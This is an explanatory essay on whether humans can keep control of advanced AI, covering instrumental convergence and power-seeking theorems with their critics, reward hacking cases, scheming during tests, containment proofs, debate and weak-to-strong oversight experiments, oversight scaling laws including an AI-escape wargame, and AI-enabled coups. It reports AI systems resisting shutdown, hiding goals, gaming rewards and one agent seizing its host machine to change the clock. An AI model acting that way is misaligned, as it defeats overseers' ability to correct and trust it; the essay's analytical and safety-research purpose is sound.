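Events since 2022 have weakened part of this reply. Grace thought demand might stay mostly with systems that turn an input into an output, such as the image generator DALL-E. The leading companies have instead moved towards agents that work for hours or days, including on AI research. These agents pursue the tasks people give them, but it is much less clear whether they also have stable goals of their own that last beyond the task, as the pessimists' argument requires.

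### Why survival serves most goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a superintelligence could still have silly or cruel goals. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, so nearly every combination of the two is possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could have great skill at all of these and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely a real system is to have any particular goal.

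Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, allows some prediction even without those odds. Certain things help with nearly any final goal, so many different agents would have reason to seek them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even if the sand-counter doesn't value its own existence, it has a reason to stay switched on, because otherwise the counting stops. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) points out that this is a problem for humans, who are currently using many of the resources that such an agent could put to its own purposes.

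*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Every state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average.

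A very small case shows the mechanism. An agent can let its operators shut it down, which puts it permanently in a single end state, "off". Or it can stay on, which takes it to a junction with three exits, each leading to a different end state where it remains. Suppose the four end states have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it heads for the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so

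Pr(shutting down is optimal) = 1/4

Pr(staying on is optimal) = 3/4

With k end states beyond the junction, the probability that staying on is the best choice is k/(k + 1), or 99% for 99 states. Staying on is best so often only because it leads to more end states, not because the AI fears death.

Turner and colleagues start from any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward, so they do not need to assume that rewards are independent. For example, four different rewards can be assigned to four end states, one of which is "off", in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward falls on a state other than "off". When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these shuffled versions. Their general result is that if the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then, under certain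 conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of states within reach. Most reward functions on the game therefore favour avoiding immediate death, including ones that have nothing to do with its usual score.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

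POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can get starting from state s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

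The proof covers optimal policies in finite models, but real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe their whole environment. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to apply to real systems too, and they conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli later extended the theorem to a much wider class of decision-makers, and Krakovna and Kramar extended it to goals an agent learns in training. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

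### What the theorems leave open

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the counting by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine end states in the small case and the three others are left alone, nine of the twelve end states are in Dreamland. Entering Dreamland is then optimal with probability 9/12, which is 3/4 again.

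If we accept this result, the danger has an absurdly easy cure. It is more plausible that an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally, but then the number of states is no guide to what the agent will do. The 3/4 depends on how the modeller divides up the world, which is a serious weakness if anyone treats the figure as a forecast.

Thorstad also questions why shuffled goals should matter. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more dangerous either, even though most shuffles of the longer list rank a crime highest. An agent's values depend on how it learned them, and the model doesn't include learning.

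Even an AI that wants power might want it only mildly. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Pessimists who predict a catastrophe have to show that AI agents would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds little tendency for AIs with different desires to pursue the same means. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he would probably fail. If an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. In a one-off choice between two acts, an AI with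 random desires is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find three slight biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires, and acts that leave it more choices later. None of these is a general bias towards survival or resources.

Gallow's random desires differ from ordinary goals, though, because he assumes that how much an agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values another, even a nearly identical one. Someone who wants to cure a disease prefers any world with more cures to a similar world with fewer, and money and laboratories tend to produce cures. Goals like this should give an agent more reason to seek resources than his calculation suggests, though not always enough to make getting them worthwhile.

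*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most useful reply to both critics. Tarsney agrees that convergence often predicts nothing, because many situations cannot be ranked by how much power they offer. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few rare successes. But an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, including its favourite, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world of many rivals, where seizing power is risky and rarely succeeds, convergence is little help in predicting what agents will do.

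Grace says that taking over the universe would probably help her find good romance, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering. It might be worth considering for a machine that could take over easily. Gallow would answer that how much effort is too much depends on what the machine wants. Tarsney also says that an agent has less reason to seek power if it already expects a very good outcome without it. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason for concern that grows with an agent's capability, but it cannot establish danger without some account of the agent's goals.

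### Whether training produces the right goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet they ended up with a taste for sweet things and invented contraception. In the same way, they argue, a system trained to be helpful may come to care about something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. Once it had more options, it would pursue that thing without regard for the people involved.

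*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligence would favour fast, reliable plans, ideally ones in which other agents make few decisions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at over 90%.

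Small experiments show training going wrong in both of the ways that worry pessimists. Sometimes the reward differs from what people want. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In other cases the reward is fine but the agent learns the wrong lesson from it. An agent that learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a Cold Takes blog post, describes a more troubling case in which mistaken overseers will sometimes penalise a true answer and reward one that fools them.

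Testing may not reveal whether an AI is trustworthy. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult he can trust, and must hire someone to run it. Both honest candidates and clever dishonest ones will do well in the interview.

Thorstad accepts that an AI's goals can go somewhat wrong but doubts that they will go wrong enough. Russell has imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in everyone alive to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence against the old fear that a machine would take a careless instruction literally because it didn't understand what people meant. But it is weak evidence about motives, since a system that intended harm would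 have every reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad's own discussion of hidden goals implies.

Grace thinks an AI's values need not match human values exactly. People's values already differ, and an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse in charge than a human stranger. She also notes that image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples and rarely omit the nose, so AI might learn human values equally well. But an image generator only has to produce typical faces, whereas a powerful agent would search for whatever scores highest by its learned idea of a good outcome. That search is likely to find the places where the idea is slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on how hard the agent optimises, so Grace's doubt about utility maximisers applies here too.

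### The first failure

Engineers usually learn from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators study the wreck, and the next model is safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method fails with superintelligence, because developers must work out their safety techniques on systems too weak to escape and then apply them to one that can. If the techniques fail then, nobody gets to try again. Turner and colleagues likewise warn that a misbehaving agent may stop its designers from deactivating it.

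Bostrom argues that the agent would also resist repair, because if people change its goals, it will stop working towards its present ones, which is a loss by its present standards. He allows exceptions, such as when others will deal with the agent only if they can see that it has adopted a goal of keeping promises. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation counts against this, since one of the three biases he finds is towards preserving desires.

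How easily humans could recover from a first failure depends a good deal on how fast AI improves. When MIRI published *The problem* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that its case relied heavily on very fast progress. The reader argued that if developers had three years to work on systems of roughly human ability, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. Developers would see at least some failures while they could still fix them, provided the systems did not hide them.

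Other AI systems might also stop one that goes wrong. If many systems of similar strength wanted different things, none could count on winning, and Tarsney's analysis suggests that seeking power would often be a poor bet for each of them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live there. This is a good reason to doubt that a single machine will seize everything, but it is less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, because rivalry between nations has never given gorillas any power. AI systems could keep one another in check and still agree to ignore people, and MIRI does not expect trade or the rule of law to prevent that. People might be safe if some of the systems cared a little about human welfare, but their safety would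 depend on those systems' goals.

Grace's broadest objection is that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do things no individual can, have aims that differ from the public's, and seek power. They cause trouble, yet hardly anyone expects them to end human control. She anticipates the reply that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, and says that pessimists should then include this difference in their argument. Pessimists can do so, because a company that plans something monstrous needs employees to carry it out, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. A company staffed by AI would lack that safeguard unless its AI workers had goals that led them to refuse too.

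### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the claim that training will not produce goals close enough to the intended ones. More capable AI will probably gain power eventually, if only because people hand it over, and companies are already building agents. But whether those agents would seek power depends on their goals. An agent that put a high enough value on obeying a shutdown order would obey it, however many end states it could reach by staying on. Similarly, being unable to correct an AI's errors is fatal only if one of them is serious.

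The evidence on this premise is thin on both sides. Pessimists rely on an analogy with evolution and on simple agents in toy worlds, while optimists rely largely on what language models say about themselves. Neither supports the confidence of MIRI's leadership. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has about a one in three chance. For the argument to reach 90%, each premise would need nearly 98%. Yudkowsky has objected that splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look improbable. Disaster could also come by other routes. Still, Grace's view fits the evidence better. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

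People would keep control of a superintelligence only if training made it willing to let them overrule it, even when it believed they were mistaken.

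## Can less capable overseers control a more capable system?

Somebody has to judge an AI's behaviour to find out whether training has made it willing to accept correction, and the people judging a superintelligence would be less capable than it is. They might still succeed, because people already have useful control over many things they don't understand. Patients hire surgeons whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and voters have some control over central bankers whose forecasts few of them could check.

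### How people delegate to experts

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal asks an agent to act on her behalf, but the agent's motives differ from hers, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) explains. The agent usually knows more as well, so the principal can't simply pay only for good work. Instead she ties the pay to results she can see, checks a sample of the work and remains free to hire someone else. The agent can still gain a little by serving its own interests, and economists call this gain an agency rent.

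Robin Hanson relies on this research in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano fears that influence-seeking AI systems could become entrenched, and that so many could then fail at once that people cannot recover. Hanson objects that this doesn't fit what economists have learned about agency failures. An accountant who knows more than his client may overcharge her or do poor work, but he doesn't normally gain ownership of her house.

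How reassuring this is depends on what restrains the accountant. Economists' models rarely include an agent much cleverer than the principal, and they usually assume that a court can enforce the contract. A patient who needs a knee operation can't judge the surgeon's technique, but a few months later she will know whether she can climb stairs. Before agreeing, she can ask another surgeon who has no reason to protect the first. If he botches the operation, a court can make him pay and a medical board can take away his licence. Because he is human, she also has a fair idea of what might tempt him, such as the fee for an operation she doesn't need. Voters can't audit a central bank's forecasts either, but they notice prices, hear from rival economists and elect the legislators who can change the bank's mandate.

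None of these supports requires the principal to be as capable as the agent, so a gap in ability does not by itself rule out control. But a superintelligence could weaken all of them. People might wait decades for the results of its advice, or learn about them only from other AI systems. A second opinion is worth little if it comes from a copy of the same model. Courts and police can protect a patient because they are stronger than any surgeon, but they might be weaker than a superintelligence, or depend on it. People would also know much less about what it wanted. The classic models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that this assumption is unrealistic for AI.

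Losing a stronger enforcer is probably the most serious of these changes. The later Merovingian kings of the Franks left officials called mayors of the palace to run their kingdom. The mayors came to command the army and hand out the land, so nobody could enforce the king's rights against them any longer. In 751 one of them, Pepin, took the crown. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares building a more intelligent machine to royal succession. In both cases, whoever hands over power has to work out beforehand how far to trust a more powerful successor, and may not fully understand their own goals.

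Tighter instructions only partly help. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that delegation requires enough discretion for the agent as well as enough alignment, because an expert who must ask permission for every step is of little use. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares the goals people give an AI to contracts, which never cover every case. Law and custom fill the gaps in contracts between people. A builder who agrees to fit a window knows not to saw through a supporting wall, even if the contract doesn't forbid it. An AI would have to learn these norms and also care about following them.

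### The argument from the halting problem

Some computer scientists think they can prove that no overseer, however well supported, could guarantee safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will finish or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer it for every program and every input.

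Suppose that somebody had a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R with its input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people. Now take any program T with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

The sealed-off run can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm only if it reaches the second line, and it reaches that line only if T finishes. Therefore

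Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I

Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and receive any input from the world. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it does not stop people from checking a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers who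 need certainty write programs in a restricted form that makes proofs about them possible, and they have verified an operating system this way. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as another use, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

Overseers could also refuse whatever they cannot verify, much as airport security bans large bottles of liquid. A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless would never let a dangerous one through. It would also reject many harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker.

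The proof also doesn't depend on a gap in ability. HaltHarm need not be intelligent, and the same steps rule out a perfect checker for phone apps. A superintelligence couldn't write the universal checker either, so by this standard it couldn't perfectly check the programs people write. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concede in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and trust them for practical purposes. They doubt that the same trust would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt does not come from the theorem. In the 2021 version, they allow that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate above zero, which is a lower risk than passengers accept when they fly.

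CSER's reply applies less well to the systems developers build. It suggests that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs because customers want them to. Their behaviour also depends on billions of numbers set by training, which nobody chose with a proof in mind. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

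Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One of his examples is a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car that waits for a safe place is less dangerous but has begun to use its own judgement, and a car that guesses he needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop relies on its judgement even more. In the extreme case, the car takes him to a gym because exercise would do him good. Yampolskiy concludes that people gain safety only by giving up control, and that no design offers both in full.

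Yampolskiy is right that people cannot fully control a more capable AI, but they don't fully control a taxi driver either. A passenger is still in charge if the driver pulls over when asked, even if the driver chooses where. Human control, meaning the ability to correct or stop AI, likewise requires AI to obey but can leave it a good deal of judgement about how. Yampolskiy also holds that a less intelligent party cannot permanently control a more intelligent one, but "permanently" is as high a standard as Russell's "forever". Even Yudkowsky, who expects the worst, has written that people should study the problem in the best available detail before declaring it impossible.

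### Weak teachers and strong students

Whether overseers can succeed often enough is an empirical question. Research on scalable oversight studies how weaker judges can supervise more capable systems. Because no superintelligence exists to test these methods on, researchers use a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the superintelligence.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong models in these experiments consistently outperformed their weak supervisors, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). They therefore did more than imitate their supervisors, since mere imitation would have reproduced the mistakes. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong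 Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that weak labels can draw out something the strong model already learned in its initial training.

If large models already have a good idea of what people want, imperfect human feedback might be enough to make them act on it. But this helps less with control, because when a model departs from its overseer's labels, the overseer can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or made one. Burns and colleagues could tell in their experiments because they had the right answers, which nobody would have for a superintelligence's hardest work. A model that has read most of what people have written may also predict human errors very well, and so learn to repeat them.

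### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone might still recognise it.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters could that year, the gains were small or absent, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Some of the earlier benefit must have come from debaters quoting passages that the judges lacked. People overseeing a superintelligence would often have a different problem, because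 they could see all the evidence but not understand it.

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the result. Compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges who stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense, since people don't learn much from a critic who knows no more than they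 do.

Judges may sometimes do better with advisers who cooperate than with advisers who argue against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges did slightly worse. But the advisers' agreement doesn't protect judges from a mistake that the advisers share.

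All of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers. A harder test is to train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model may learn to win the judge's approval without solving the problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on maths problems, with a smaller model's approval as the only reward. Without a critic, the judge soon approved more and more wrong solutions, and accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The judge solved only about 67% of the problems, so it helped train a model better than itself.

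That is good evidence that a weaker overseer can be useful, but Kenton and colleagues had to adjust the game to get this result. In early trials without a word limit on the critiques, the critic soon won almost every round. They caught the problem because maths problems have answers to check against, but developers would need debate most for work that has no such answers.

Human judges matter most for human control, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of a strong model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).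 Weighted voting among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped people here, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weaker AI judges mostly started much higher and gained less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. Developers who replace human judges with AI to save money can't assume that the benefits will carry over.

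### When people rely on an assistant

An overseer who approves everything will look very accurate if the AI is usually right, but she contributes nothing, because an overseer's value lies in the cases where the AI is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three raters for each question.

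People answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. But the automatic methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between human and AI answers did slightly worse on average than always trusting the better of the two.

They also gave the raters AI help. One assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and the other split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but where the AI's own answer was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. People correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two assistants. The assistants seem the most likely cause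 of the drop, though the comparison doesn't strictly prove it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem on 122 questions that were difficult for the AI. Help raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

These raters were paid online workers, and trained inspectors might do better. Still, the results show that an AI assistant can make people agree with an AI system more often without making them better at catching its mistakes. This is evidence against the common hope that people can keep up with more capable AI simply by asking AI to explain its work.

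### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a given gap in ability costs the overseer. They had many language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

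p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins half the games when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability, using ratings from a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On that site, a 400-point gap means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across such a gap.

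| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other players vote out a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but that rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. In every game, the overseer's chances generally fall further as the capability gap widens. These figures are extrapolated from simple games in which researchers told the models to play the villain, so they shouldn't be taken as the odds of controlling a more capable AI in practice.

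The differences between games may be more useful than the percentages. In debate and the wargame, more capable models made better overseers but hardly better opponents. In the code game, greater capability helped the opponent more than the overseer. Oversight designers can therefore look for tasks where it helps the overseer more.

Overseers can also divide a large capability gap into small steps. People, or an AI they trust, check a slightly more capable system, which then checks the next one, and so on. Developers may need such a chain if they want AI to do much of the alignment research. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when an overseer has the advantage over an equally capable system. When the system being overseen has that advantage, a single step is better, because each further step is another chance for oversight to fail.

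Suppose each generation correctly verifies the next with probability 0.95. The chance that ten steps all succeed is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The chance that every step succeeds is below one half after 14 steps. A 95% chance of getting through all ten steps would require each one to succeed about 99.5% of the time. For comparison, American rules require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

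This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a mistake. Neither assumption is quite realistic. If one shared blind spot caused every failure, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the overall chance of success would stay at 95%. If people caught and repaired half of the failures, it would be about 78%. On the other hand, the example holds the success rate at 95% for each step even as the systems move further beyond human understanding, and a generation that wrongly passed the test might make the next check worse. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether people can still undo a bad approval, which again depends on whether they or the system are stronger when they try.

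### Claims that are easy to check

A large gap in capability matters much less when the overseer has a good way to test a claim. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls are red and green. The man can't see the difference, but he can hide the balls behind his back, swap them or not, show them again and ask whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get ten answers in a row right less than once in a thousand tries. After ten correct answers, the man can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see it himself.

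Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Around 1990 they showed that a verifier with modest computing power can check a very wide range of claims from a prover with unlimited power. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adapts the idea to a person questioning a single language model. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so the model gains nothing by being persuasive. A similar approach has succeeded in practice with the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accept its computer-checked proof without going through all the cases by hand.

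Many of the decisions that matter for control can't be checked quickly. No one can test today whether a new constitution, a military strategy or an economic plan will still suit people in thirty years. Overseers have some other evidence, such as the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but researchers have reported that this reasoning is becoming harder to read. People would have to try such decisions on a small scale, watch what happened and keep the option of reversing them. They could do this with advice they only partly understood, but it would be slow, and they would lose much of the benefit of a superintelligent adviser.

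Overseers may also not use the methods they have because doing so would slow them down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow this gap by giving overseers better tools, or widen it by making more oversight necessary. But even a company that can check its systems properly may decide not to, because checking costs money and delays the next release.

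## Would humans lose control only if something specific went wrong?

AI systems start out under human control. A company decides to train one, pays for the computers, chooses which files it can open, and withdraws it if it misbehaves. Many people therefore expect capable AI to stay under human direction unless something specific goes wrong. Russell holds a version of this view and looks to better-designed objectives to keep humans in control.

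This view helps engineers decide where to look for problems, which a general fear of clever machines does not. But people could describe almost any loss of control afterwards as a specific failure. The view is reassuring only if developers can find the failures in time and fix each one without causing another.

### How control could fail

Sometimes developers specify the wrong goal. They reward results they can measure, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. In a recent case described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent in training had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine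 it was running on and changed the time. It earned a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

An AI can learn a habit from a sensible reward and then use it where it shouldn't. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and gives them a tool for exchanging messages. The company believes this training led other agents to leave notes for one another, even though they had no such tool and should have worked alone.

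Scheming is more worrying because the system would hide the failure. An AI that wanted something its developers would not allow might behave well during tests and wait until they gave it more power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that such a system would have to care about what happened after the tests, expect to gain enough by waiting, and avoid detection. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a further precondition, that the system knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use.

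If training fails, good security can still limit the damage. If three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But barriers that share a weak point can fail together, and a capable agent can search for that point. Thieves could also copy a model and strip out its safeguards, and its developer could not switch off the copy.

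Competition makes all of these failures more likely. A safer system may cost more or do less, and researchers call the difference an alignment tax. A company that builds the safer system may lose customers to one that doesn't. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to use risky systems first and others to feel pressure to follow, even if none of them wants a dangerous system.

### When the AI obeys

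People could also lose control to other people whose AI works perfectly. So far, anyone seizing a country has needed many others to cooperate, and people can refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else put together.

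Legislators could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and outside experts could check AI systems for hidden loyalties. Rival companies and branches of government might also have their own AI. These protections are sensible, but they have to be in place early, because a leader who already commands the AI can dismiss the experts.

Some of the usual remedies for misaligned AI make this danger worse. More obedient systems are less likely to act against their owners, but they are also more useful to an owner who wants to use them against everyone else. Protecting a powerful model from theft also means that fewer people have access to it.

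### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking. These systems also make plans and understand what it would take to gain power over people. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

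| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
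| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warns readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

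The 5% figure also depends on two premises that don't bear on whether people could keep control of AI that surpassed them. The first premise concerns whether anyone can build such AI, and the last concerns how bad disempowerment would be. Without those two, the product of the probabilities is about 8%. Companies have since shown that they badly want to build agents, and if the second premise, about the incentive to do so, is also treated as certain, the figure rises to just over 10%.

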